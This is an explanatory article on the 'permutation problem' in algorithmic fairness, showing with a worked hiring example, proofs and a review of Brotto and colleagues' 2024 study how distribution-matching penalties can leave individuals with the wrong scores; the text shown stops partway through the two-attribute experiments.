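# The permutation problem in fair scoring: why matching score distributions can leave people with the wrong scores

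## What does it mean to match score distributions?

The permutation problem is a limitation of one family of methods for making automated scores fairer. These methods adjust the distribution of the scores, meaning which values occur and how often, until it is close to one considered fair. Because a distribution doesn't show who has which score, the scores can have the right distribution overall while individual people have scores that should have gone to someone else. The problem can arise wherever organisations use scores to choose between people, such as in hiring, lending and university admissions.

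### Scores, groups and selection

A score is a number that a model gives a person, which an organisation then uses to rank or select people. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes software that scores CVs against job descriptions, estimates competencies from computer games and infers personality traits from recorded video interviews. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. In a lawsuit of January 2026, two job applicants allege that the hiring platform Eightfold secretly rated applicants' "likelihood of success" on a scale from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026).

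Organisations turn scores into decisions in two common ways. With a cutoff, everyone who scores above a fixed number passes. With top-k selection, the k highest scorers pass, whatever their scores. A lender that will accept any sufficiently safe borrower needs a cutoff, while an employer with five interview slots takes the top five.

A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute that should not put them at a disadvantage, such as gender, age, disability or ethnic origin. Past data often reflect such a disadvantage. Fabris and colleagues point to measurement errors in hiring data that are more severe for some groups than for others. These errors matter most in the variables that models learn to predict, because those variables reflect the biases of human raters. A model trained to predict the ratings will tend to reproduce their errors.

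An invented example with six applicants, three women and three men, makes this concrete.

| Applicant | Group | Biased score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 40 | 70 |
| B | Women | 50 | 50 |
| C | Women | 60 | 60 |
| D | Men | 60 | 50 |
| E | Men | 70 | 60 |
| F | Men | 80 | 70 |

The biased score is the one the employer has, either the output of an existing system or a past rating used to train a new model. The fair score is the one the person would receive without the unwanted influence. Applicant A lost 30 points for a career gap, B and C have the scores they should have, and each man has 10 points too many. In real cases, the method assumes the values in the last column, which hardly anyone ever observes.

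A score distribution shows how many people received each score, but not who received it. The women's biased scores consist of one 40, one 50 and one 60. Their fair scores consist of one 50, one 60 and one 70, and so do the men's.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is the condition that decisions, or the scores behind them, have the same distribution in every protected group. For decisions it means equal selection rates. If $\hat{Y}=1$ stands for selection and $S$ for the group, the condition for two groups is

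$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1).$$

Whether the six applicants satisfy it depends on the cutoff. In the next table, applicants are selected if their biased score is above the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Women selected | Men selected | Gap in selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| From 40 to just under 50 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1/3 |
| From 50 to just under 60 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2/3 |
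| From 60 to just under 70 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| From 70 to just under 80 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 80 and above | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

An employer with a cutoff of 35 could report perfect parity on these scores, but with a cutoff of 65 would select two men and no women. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes parity at one cutoff from strong demographic parity, in which every group has the same score distribution and so the same selection rate at every cutoff.

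A weaker condition, also common, requires only that the groups have the same average score. Their distributions can still differ. Suppose one group scores 40, 60 and 80 and another scores 55, 60 and 65. Both average 60, but only the first group has anyone above a cutoff of 70.

Demographic parity is one of several fairness standards, and it is contested. Equalised odds, for example, compares groups only among people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who did repay. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) note in *findr*, a study of credit scoring, that these criteria generally conflict when outcome rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect. Parity is a reasonable aim for the six applicants because the example is constructed so that both groups have the same fair distribution, which can't be assumed in real data.

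### The Wasserstein distance

A training procedure that matches two score distributions needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

For single numbers such as scores it is easy to compute. Sort each group from lowest to highest, pair the lowest with the lowest, the second with the second and so on, and average the gaps. The women's biased scores are 40, 50 and 60 and the men's are 60, 70 and 80, so

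$$W_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(|40-60| + |50-70| + |60-80|\big) = 20 \text{ points.}$$

No other pairing gives a smaller average. When the groups differ in size, the calculation compares values at the same percentile instead of the same position. With $Q_0(u)$ and $Q_1(u)$ as the scores at percentile $u$ in the two groups, the general formula is

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |Q_0(u) - Q_1(u)|\,du.$$

The subscript 1 marks a plain average of the gaps. The Wasserstein-2 distance squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Here every gap is 20, so the squared distance $W_2^2$ is 400 and $W_2$ is again 20. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) also uses a version that equals the largest gap at any rank.

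Jiang and colleagues proved that, for scores between 0 and 1, $W_1$ equals the gap in selection rates averaged over all possible cutoffs. For the six applicants, scored from 0 to 100, the gap is 1/3 over 10 points of the scale, 2/3 over the next 20, 1/3 over another 10, and zero elsewhere. The average over the whole scale is 0.2, which matches their $W_1$ of 20 points out of 100. A distance of zero therefore means that the groups have equal selection rates at every cutoff.

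*Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists two other distances alongside the Wasserstein distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap in the table above, 2/3. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of scores. It is also 2/3 here, because the groups share only the value 60. If D's score changes from 60 to 61, the groups have no value in common and total variation jumps to its maximum of 1, while $W_1$ rises only from 20 to 20⅓. Samples of real scores seldom contain exactly the same values, so this is a practical reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance, and it is the reason Jiang and colleagues give.

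### Adding the distance to the training objective

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, written $\theta$, to make some quantity as small as possible. Ordinarily that quantity is the prediction loss $R(\theta)$, which measures how far the model's scores lie from the labels in the training data. Distribution matching adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \lambda \, D(\theta).$$

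$D(\theta)$ is the distribution-matching penalty, usually a Wasserstein distance or its square. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight of this penalty relative to the prediction loss. At $\lambda=0$ the penalty has no effect, and the model learns only to reproduce its labels. As $\lambda$ grows, training puts more emphasis on bringing the distributions closer, even if the model fits the labels less well.

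Suppose a model can give each of the six applicants any score, the loss is the average squared difference from the biased scores, and the penalty is $W_2^2$ between the women's and men's score distributions. The best solution raises every woman's score and lowers every man's by the same number of points, $t$. The loss is then $t^2$ and the penalty is $(20-2t)^2$, so the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty is smallest at $t = 40\lambda/(1+4\lambda)$.

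| $\lambda$ | Points each score moves | Remaining gap between groups | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| Very large | Close to 10 | Close to 0 | Close to 100 |

The last column counts errors against the biased scores, which are the only labels available, so a higher figure does not by itself mean that the applicants are worse served.

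Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit on the distance. Wang and colleagues show that, under squared loss with two groups, the effect of a binding limit depends on the type of distance. A limit on $W_2$ shrinks the gap at every rank by the same factor, while a limit on $W_1$ removes small gaps completely and reduces larger ones by a fixed amount.

### Reference matching and group matching

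The penalty needs a target, and published methods take it from two different places.

Reference matching pushes the scores of the whole population towards a distribution that someone has judged fair in advance. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning* by Brotto, Loubes and colleagues (2024), for instance, specialists such as economists, sociologists and lawyers supply this distribution. Sorted together regardless of group, the six applicants' biased scores are 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, and the reference would be 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70. Only the lowest and highest scores differ, by 10 points each, so the distance is 20/6, or about 3.3 points.

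Group matching moves the score distributions of two or more protected groups towards each other, without using an outside reference. For the six applicants, this means closing the 20-point gap between women and men. With several groups, moving each distribution towards a common middle is convenient. Jiang and colleagues use the barycentre, which is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. The barycentre is computed from the groups' own scores, and no expert has endorsed it.

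A standard example of group matching is the method in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* by Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019). Their network gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and predicts "yes" above 0.5. The training objective is the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times $W_2^2$ between the two groups' scores. The network trains on small batches, and the penalty pulls each person's score in a batch towards the score at the same rank in the other group. In the example, A has the lowest score among the women and D the lowest among the men, so the penalty pulls A's 40 upwards and D's 60 downwards.

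Risser and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, which cover 45,222 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 US dollars a year, and the protected attribute is gender. They measured fairness by disparate impact, the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, for which 0.8 is a common minimum. The penalty raised disparate impact from 0.37 to 0.68, still short of 0.8, and reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.78. The network correctly predicted a high income for 83% of the women who had one, up from 64%, but it also wrongly predicted a high income for 20% of the other women, up from 5%.

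A second experiment comes closer to the situation of the six applicants, because the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels. They trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits as high (5 or above) or low, and turned a random half of the images upside down to serve as the disadvantaged group. In that group's training data, they mislabelled 65% of the sevens as low, but they left the test labels correct. The network recognised 83% of the disadvantaged group's high digits without the penalty and 91% with it, while overall accuracy hardly changed in either group. Matching the groups was the right target here because random assignment had made them alike to begin with.

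It was hard to choose a good value of $\lambda$. In one test, the network predicted whether annotators had called people in celebrity photographs attractive, with youth as the protected attribute. Disparate impact reached about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but it exceeded 0.8 only with a heavy loss. At high values of $\lambda$, the results varied erratically between runs.

In *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023) later extended the method to neural networks that choose among many occupations. They applied it to more than 400,000 LinkedIn biographies of the kind that developers use to train job recommendation systems.

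### Why developers use these penalties

The penalty is appealing partly because it does not depend on a cutoff. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that lending cutoffs shift with the money available, how much risk the lender will accept, and regulation. A correction that equalises approval rates at this year's cutoff may fail at next year's. Their penalty uses the full score distributions, which reduces the dependence on any one cutoff, although they stress that it does not guarantee a particular level of fairness at each cutoff. The same property makes the distance useful for measuring disparity, and *RECAST* (2026) uses $W_1$ between groups' scores as a "threshold-invariant" measure.

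The penalty also suits gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, based on how a slight change in each score would affect the objective. Selection rates almost never provide this information. If the cutoff is 0.5, raising a score from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the selection rate unchanged, while a tiny step across 0.5 makes it jump. The Wasserstein distance responds to both changes in proportion to their size. It takes little more than sorting to compute and has a usable gradient almost everywhere. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) gives theoretical support for training on samples by proving that the gradients computed from a sample approach those for the whole population as the sample grows.

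The remaining advantage is that neither penalty requires a fair score for each individual. Group matching for demographic parity needs only each person's score and group, and reference matching needs only the scores and the target distribution. Equalised odds requires the true outcome for every person in the training data, but in hiring the recorded outcome is often a rating by the same managers whose judgement is in doubt. An employer could therefore apply either penalty to the six applicants without knowing that A should have had a 70.

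## Why can the penalty be zero when people have the wrong scores?

When $\lambda$ is very large, group matching raises each woman's score in the six-applicant example by 10 points and lowers each man's by 10.

| Applicant | Group | Fair score | Score after group matching | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| B | Women | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| C | Women | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| D | Men | 50 | 50 | 0 |
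| E | Men | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| F | Men | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The women now score 50, 60 and 70, and so do the men, so the distance between the groups is zero. Together the six scores exactly match the fair reference of 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 70, so a reference-matching penalty would be zero too. All three men have the right scores, but none of the women does. A has B's right score, B has C's and C has A's.

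Brotto and colleagues named this the permutation problem, after the mathematical word for a rearrangement. Their example is two sets of scores that contain the same values in different places. The people in the first and third positions have the top score in one set, and the person in the second position has it in the other, so an employer would choose different people depending on the set.

### Rearranging the scores leaves the distribution unchanged

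The proof for a finite number of people is short. Let $s_i$ be the score of person $i$, with $n$ people in all. The score distribution consists of the share of people at each value $v$:

$$p_s(v) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : s_i = v\},$$

where # means "the number of". Now rearrange the scores, so that person $i$ receives the score that belonged to person $\pi(i)$. Each score still goes to exactly one person, so the number of people at each value stays the same and $p_s$ does not change. A distribution-matching penalty depends only on $p_s$ and a target distribution $q$. Its value $D(p_s, q)$ is therefore the same before and after the rearrangement.

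If the target is the distribution of the fair scores, the penalty is zero for the fair scores and therefore for every rearrangement of them. If the distance used is zero only between identical distributions, a zero penalty also means that people have the fair scores in some order, but it does not show which order.

A similar argument covers a whole population. Describe each person by features $X$, such as qualifications and experience, and let $f^*(X)$ be the fair score. A measure-preserving map $m$ replaces each person's features with other features in a way that leaves their distribution across the population unchanged. It plays the part of the rearrangement. Because $m(X)$ and $X$ have the same distribution,

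$$P\big(f^*(m(X)) \le t\big) = P\big(f^*(X) \le t\big) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A model that computes $f^*(m(x))$ gives people the fair scores of others, and its score distribution is exactly right.

Suppose ability follows a bell curve centred on 60 and the fair score equals ability. The map $m(x) = 120 - x$ reflects the curve about its centre and leaves its shape unchanged. The resulting model gives a person with an ability of 80 a score of 40, and vice versa.

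*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reflection to explain a failure outside fairness research. In domain transfer, a model learns to convert one kind of data into another without matched examples. Existing methods trained to rotate upright handwritten digits changed a 7 into a different digit. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier results showing that maps of this kind exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. More data does not help, because the argument already assumes that the developer knows both distributions exactly.

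### Other penalties share the problem

The proof also works for measures other than the Wasserstein distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance uses the share of people at or below each score, and total variation uses the share in each set of scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' frequencies, $\sum_v p(v)\log\big(p(v)/q(v)\big)$. None of these quantities changes when people exchange scores.

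Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a kernel method, meaning that it relies on a function $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two scores are. It compares the average similarity within each set of scores with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(r_i,r_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,r_j).$$

Here the $s_i$ are the $n$ scores in one set and the $r_j$ are the $m$ scores in the other. Each sum runs over all pairs, so the order of the people makes no difference. With the simplest kernel, $k(a,b)=ab$, the formula reduces to the squared gap between the two average scores. Kim and colleagues include this squared gap as a baseline penalty in their experiments.

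An adversarial penalty instead uses a second network. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, this adversary predicts each person's group from the model's output, and training penalises the model when the predictions are accurate. The adversary receives only the score, so it does best by predicting whichever group is more common at that score. With two groups of equal size, its best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+\text{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions. If the distributions are the same, the adversary can do no better than chance, even if every individual has the wrong score.

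The next table applies six penalties to the women's and men's scores. The MMD row uses the kernel $e^{-|a-b|/10}$.

| Measure | Biased scores | Fair scores | Scores after group matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence, women relative to men | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Squared MMD | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary's best accuracy | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

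The KL divergence is infinite for the biased scores because no man scores 40 or 50. The choice of penalty still matters for training, but it doesn't help distinguish the last two columns.

### Counting the possible assignments

Reference matching fixes the six scores at 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 70. Six people can stand in $6! = 720$ orders, but exchanging two equal scores changes nothing, so the number of distinct assignments is

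$$\frac{6!}{2!\,2!\,2!} = 90.$$

In 36 of the 90 assignments, each group has one 50, one 60 and one 70. There are 36 because the women's scores can be arranged in $3! = 6$ ways, and so can the men's. The other 54 match the reference but leave the groups unequal. For example, the women could have 50, 50 and 60 while the men have 60, 70 and 70. An employer who brought both penalties to zero would still have 36 possible assignments, of which one is right.

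Suppose that someone picked one of the 90 at random. Each applicant would have a one-in-three chance of the right score, since two of the six scores have the right value, so on average two applicants would have it. Without repeated values the result is worse. If $n$ people have $n$ different fair scores, each has a $1/n$ chance of receiving the right one, and the expected number of people with the right score is

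$$n \times \frac{1}{n} = 1.$$

If distinct scores are shuffled at random within a group, on average one person gets the right score, whether the group has ten people or ten million. For all but the smallest groups, the chance that nobody gets the right score is about 37%.

These figures are not a forecast, because training does not shuffle people at random, but they show that a penalty of zero guarantees little by itself. If every applicant received a 60, the average squared error against the fair scores would be 66.7. For an assignment chosen at random from the 90, the expected error is twice that, 133.3. Yet the Wasserstein-1 penalty is 6.7 when everyone has a 60 and zero for all 90 assignments, so the option with the larger expected error has the lower penalty.

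### Group matching leaves the score values open

Reference matching at least ensures that the right values occur. Under group matching, the penalty is zero whenever the women and the men have the same three scores, whatever those scores are. For example, it is zero if each group scores 1, 2 and 3, or if all six applicants score 0. Each choice of three different values again allows 36 assignments, and the number of choices is unlimited.

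Kim and colleagues describe this freedom in terms of matching people across groups. They prove that every model with perfect parity implies a way to pair members of one group with members of the other so that both people in a pair have the same score. Conversely, they prove that for any pairing, if a model gives paired people scores that differ by at most $\delta$ on average, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' score distributions is at most $\delta$. This distance is the average gap under the best pairing, so it cannot exceed the average gap under any other. A model could therefore achieve parity by pairing the strongest women with the weakest men and giving both people in each pair the same score.

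Kim and colleagues give an example in which a feature $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. One model accepts everyone above ½. Another accepts people above ½ in one group and below ½ in the other. Both models accept half of each group, so both satisfy parity perfectly, but the second always gives opposite decisions to two people from different groups with the same $x$. Kim and colleagues relate such cases to the "self-fulfilling prophecy" that Cynthia Dwork and co-authors warned about in 2012, in which an organisation meets a group target by selecting less qualified members of a group over more qualified ones.

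### Where the penalty pushes each score

Even if many assignments have zero penalty, training might still tend towards the right one. The gradient shows whether it does. Suppose first that training can adjust every score freely. Let $k_i$ be the rank of person $i$, counted from the lowest score, and let $r_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th lowest value in the reference. The squared Wasserstein-2 penalty is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i - r_{(k_i)}\big)^2.$$

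If no two people are tied, a sufficiently small change in one score leaves all the ranks as they were. The target for each person then stays fixed, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i} = \frac{2}{n}\big(s_i - r_{(k_i)}\big).$$

Gradient descent moves the score in the opposite direction, towards the target value at the person's current rank:

$$s_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,s_i + \alpha\, r_{(k_i)},$$

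where $\alpha$ depends on the step size and lies between 0 and 1 for ordinary small steps. If person $i$ has a lower score than person $j$, then $i$ also has a lower or equal target, so $i$ still has the lower score after the step. The penalty never makes two people change places.

Among the six applicants, A's score moves from 40 to 50, F's moves from 80 to 70, and the others stay the same. The scores for A to F are then 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 70. The penalty is zero, but A is still 20 points short, and D and E each have 10 points too many.

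Correcting these scores would first raise the penalty. To reach the fair scores, A must rise by 20 points while D and E each fall by 10. If all three move at a steady pace, the penalty increases from zero to 11.1 a third of the way there and returns to zero only at the end. Each of the 90 assignments is a separate local minimum, so gradient descent on the penalty stays at whichever one it reaches.

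Group matching works in almost the same way. For two groups of $m$ people, *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* uses half the squared distance,

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(s^0_{(i)} - s^1_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $s^0_{(i)}$ and $s^1_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores in the two groups. Its derivative with respect to $s^0_{(i)}$ is $\tfrac{1}{m}\big(s^0_{(i)} - s^1_{(i)}\big)$, so each person moves towards the current score of the person with the same rank in the other group. The order within each group stays the same, although members of different groups can overtake each other. C starts 10 points behind E and finishes 10 points ahead, but A remains last among the women.

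When the groups differ in size, pairing by percentile can give one person several partners. With two women and three men, the lower-scoring woman's target is two-thirds of the lowest man's score plus one-third of the middle man's. Within each group, a higher-scoring person still never gets a lower target, so the group keeps the same order. The Wasserstein-1 penalty pushes scores in the same direction, but with constant strength instead of in proportion to the gap.

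### How a shared network can reorder people

A real model cannot set each score freely. It computes every score from a person's features with the same parameters $\theta$, so the gradient for the parameters combines everyone's pulls:

$$\nabla_\theta P = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i - r_{(k_i)}\big)\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x_i).$$

A change to the model that moves one person's score towards a target also moves the scores of everyone with similar features, but it may hardly move the scores of people with different features. One person's score can then overtake another's.

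Suppose group matching can change only the points the model gives for a career gap, and only A has one. The men's scores stay at 60, 70 and 80. A's score first rises from 40 towards a target of 60, the lowest of the men's scores. At 50 it passes B's, so the target becomes 70, and at 60 it passes C's, so the target becomes 80. A finishes at 80, which restores the correct order among the women but gives A 10 points too many.

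Suppose instead that training can change only the points for a degree that B alone holds. B then passes C and finishes at 80, although B's fair score is 50. The squared penalty falls in both cases, from 400 to 67 with the career gap and from 400 to 167 with the degree. Who moves ahead depends on which features the model can use, and the penalty does not measure whether those features are related to the bias.

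Risser and colleagues' experiment with celebrity photographs is a real example. They treated youth as the protected attribute and trained one network without a penalty and another with a variant of the penalty that matches the distributions of squared errors between groups. Among the people whose "attractive" scores differed most between the two networks, the penalised network gave higher scores to those with eyeglasses and relatively dark tans, by up to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower scores to women with very pale skin and no eyeglasses, by up to 0.61. In the training data, eyeglasses were 4.71 times as common among older people as among younger ones, and pale skin was 1.8 times as common among the young. The researchers considered the shifts consistent with these patterns. But the network changed individuals' scores according to traits associated with age, and there were no fair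 scores to check the changes against.

### Does the prediction loss fix the order?

Developers seldom train on the penalty alone. They also use a prediction loss, which compares each person's score with that person's own label and so depends on who has which score. One could therefore argue that the penalty only needs to provide the right values, because the loss will put them in the right order.

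The loss does choose an order, and simple algebra shows which. Take two people with labels $y_i < y_j$ and two available scores $a < b$. Giving $a$ to $i$ and $b$ to $j$, instead of the other way round, reduces the total squared error by

$$2(b-a)(y_j-y_i),$$

which is always positive. Repeating this comparison for every pair shows that the best arrangement puts the scores in the same order as the labels. If the labels are different from one another, the loss reduces all the possible assignments to one.

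If the labels were the fair scores, that assignment would be correct, but the developer could then train on the labels without a penalty. The methods exist because the labels are biased. According to Risser and colleagues, the errors may come from inexperienced human labellers, from another algorithm that labelled the data automatically, or from wider discrimination in society.

With the biased scores as labels, the prediction loss for the six applicants is as follows.

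| Assignment | Average squared error against biased labels | Average squared error against fair scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values in the order of the labels | 33.3 | 100 |
| Scores after group matching | 100 | 100 |
| Fair scores | 200 | 0 |
| Average over all 90 assignments | 233.3 | 133.3 |

All the assignments in the table match the reference, so a reference-matching penalty cannot distinguish between them. The loss is much lower for the first row, where A has 50 points, than for the others. It is only slightly lower for the fair scores than for a random assignment, mainly because the 70 points A deserves differ from A's label by 30.

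The objection is stronger when most labels are correct, as in the handwritten-digit experiment by Risser and colleagues, where the penalty helped the group with the corrupted labels. Only sevens were affected, and they made up about a tenth of the images, so six or seven in every hundred of that group's labels were wrong. The remaining labels gave the network plenty of correct information about which digits were high. The penalty could then push the group's scores up overall while the loss kept the digits apart.

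In a second version of the experiment, the researchers first trained a network briefly, then mislabelled images in the same group that it had rated least likely to be high digits. The penalty again made the two groups' positive rates more alike, but this time accuracy held steady instead of improving. This may be because the errors followed a visible pattern, which a network can learn from its labels just as it learns a correct one. Managers who consistently mark people down for career gaps make this kind of error.

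Brotto and colleagues conclude that training cannot put the values in the right order without labels that show which person should have which score. Their objective leaves out the biased labels and instead adds the squared error on a small number of people whose biased and fair scores are both known.

### Matching within smaller cells

Another way to restrict the rearrangements is to divide people into cells and match the distribution in each cell separately. People can then exchange scores only with others in the same cell. If the cells contain $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_K$ people, the number of rearrangements that keep the penalty at zero falls from $n!$ to

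$$n_1! \times n_2! \times \cdots \times n_K!.$$

Using separate fair references for women and men reduces the six applicants' 90 possible assignments to 36. Suppose the employer also knows that A, C, E and F later did the job well and that B and D did not. Cells based on both group and outcome put A with C and E with F, and leave B and D each alone. That leaves $2! \times 1! \times 2! \times 1! = 4$ assignments. B and D are now certain to have the right scores, but A could still have C's 60 while C has A's 70.

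The numbers remain large in bigger populations. The next table assumes 100 people with 100 different fair scores.

| Cells | Rearrangements with zero penalty | Average number of right scores in a random rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 people | $9.3 \times 10^{157}$ | 1 |
| 2 of 50 | $9.3 \times 10^{128}$ | 2 |
| 4 of 25 | $5.8 \times 10^{100}$ | 4 |
| 20 of 5 | $3.8 \times 10^{41}$ | 20 |
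| 50 of 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 50 |
| 100 of 1 | 1 | 100 |

The last column equals the number of cells, because a random rearrangement leaves an average of one person per cell with the right score. Going from one cell to four removes almost all the original rearrangements, but 96 of the 100 people would still typically have the wrong score.

Using cells can help more in domain transfer than this count suggests. Shrestha and colleagues describe earlier work that matched many pairs of conditional distributions at once, such as the distributions of images that share a particular label. A single map had to fit every pair, and the more distributions a rearrangement must preserve, the less likely it is to exist. A scoring model that receives the cell as an input doesn't have this restriction, because it can rearrange each cell differently.

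Using cells also requires more information. Shrestha and colleagues point out that every example needs a label for its cell, which may be expensive or unavailable. Reference matching also needs a fair distribution for each cell. Group matching needs no reference. Risser and colleagues describe a version that compares the groups only among people with the same true outcome, but it still doesn't determine what the scores should be within each outcome.

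Cells based on outcomes are also only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. If managers wrongly record that A did the job badly, A joins B in a cell where the fair score is 50, and a penalty of zero then guarantees that A has the wrong score. Only cells of one person fully determine who gets which score, and setting their targets requires everyone's fair score, which a developer could instead train on directly.

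## What did the study that named the problem find, and does its fix work?

In the February 2024 paper that named the permutation problem, Brotto and colleagues proposed having experts work out the fair scores of only a few people and using the penalty to help with everyone else. In their simulations, labelled pairs for 1% of the population cut the average squared error on that population from 0.71 to 0.009. On new people, the error fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.32. The simulations also supplied information that an employer would not have.

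Two of the six researchers, Jean-Michel Loubes and Laurent Risser, had earlier helped develop the group-matching penalty tested on the Adult census data. That penalty needs separate groups, such as women and men, while the new method is meant for attributes that vary continuously, such as age or financial status.

### The model and the training objective

Brotto and colleagues describe each person by attributes $x$ and write the biased score as

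$$y(x) = f^*(x) + u(x),$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the fair score and $u(x)$ is the bias. If everyone lost the same number of points, the ranking would still be correct. Here the bias depends on the person's attributes, a situation that econometricians call endogeneity. For applicant A, $u$ is −30.

The correction has two steps. The first smooths the biased scores by replacing each one with an average over people with similar attributes. This removes much of the random noise but leaves any bias that similar people share. In the second step, a neural network turns the smoothed scores into corrected scores $\hat f_\theta(x)$. Training minimises

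$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}} \big(f^*(x_i) - \hat f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, W_1\big(p_{f^*},\, p_{\hat f_\theta}\big).$$

The sum covers only the labelled people, $\mathcal{L}$, while the distance compares the distributions of fair and corrected scores over the whole population. The network uses the biased scores as input, not as labels. Machine learning researchers call this weak supervision, because only a small part of the training data has correct labels.

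The penalty supplies the right values, and each labelled pair shows who should get one of them. For the six applicants, knowing that A should have 70 reduces the 90 possible assignments to 30. Knowing B's fair score as well leaves 12.

### One attribute: success without labels

The first experiment simulated 1,000 people with a single attribute $x$, evenly spaced from −3 to 3. The fair score was $x^2$. The bias averaged $2x$, plus random noise, so people with positive $x$ gained points on average and people with negative $x$ lost them. The fair score is 9 at both $x=3$ and $x=-3$, but the average biased score is 15 at $x=3$ and 3 at $x=-3$.

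The researchers smoothed the scores over ten neighbours and trained the network for 300 passes with the penalty alone. On the training population, the corrected scores were almost indistinguishable from the fair ones. The researchers then made a test population by randomly shifting the range of $x$ by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the errors were again small.

The errors were somewhat larger than the paper states. It gives an "error norm" of 53.576 over 1,000 people and converts this to an average squared error of about 0.005, but dividing 53.576 by 1,000 gives 0.054, ten times as much. The same division comes close to the stated averages in the other experiments, so the "norm" must be a sum of squared errors. Even 0.054 is tiny compared with the variance of the fair scores, 7.2, which is the average squared error that would result from giving everyone the average score.

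For comparison, the researchers tried instrumental variables, a standard tool in econometrics. An instrument is an extra variable related to the attribute but not to the bias, which helps separate the two. The estimates were far off with two instruments and better with 10 or 25, but still less accurate than the network's. Collecting that many extra variables would also be expensive. However, the network had an advantage in this comparison because only it used the true distribution of fair scores.

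### Does a good starting point explain the success?

According to the previous section's argument, the penalty alone should not have been able to find the right order. Brotto and colleagues attribute the result to the smoothed scores already being close enough to the fair ones. This explanation has some support, since the correlation between the average biased scores and the fair scores is 0.61 here, compared with less than 0.3 in the two-attribute experiments, where the penalty alone failed.

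But 0.61 is not enough. The smoothed scores lie close to $x^2 + 2x$, so their average squared error is about 12. Giving everyone the average fair score would be more accurate.

The people at $x=-3$ and $x=1$ both have a smoothed score of about 3, but their fair scores are 9 and 1. If training had kept the order of the smoothed scores and only corrected their values, both people would have received about 4, and the average squared error for the population would have been 5.8.

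Reordering people by their smoothed scores would not solve this either. Any rule that uses only a person's smoothed score must treat these two people alike, and the best such rule has an average squared error of about 3.6. The network's error was 0.054, so it must have used information other than the smoothed score.

Each layer of the network has 1,000 neurons, the same as the number of people, which suggests that the network takes the whole population's scores as one input. The scores appear to be listed in order of $x$, so a person's place in the list would reveal $x$. The network could then treat the person at the start of the list, where $x=-3$, differently from the person two-thirds of the way along, where $x=1$.

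This explains how the network could produce the right scores, but not why it did so without labels, since the penalty does not depend on the order of the scores.

### Two attributes: the right values in the wrong places

The next experiments used 10,000 simulated people, arranged in a 100 by 100 grid by two attributes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each running from −3 to 3. The researchers tried two fair scores. One was $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, the distance from the centre of the grid, which looks like a cone when plotted. The other was $\sin(x_1^2)+\cos(x_2^2)$, which forms waves that narrow towards the edges.

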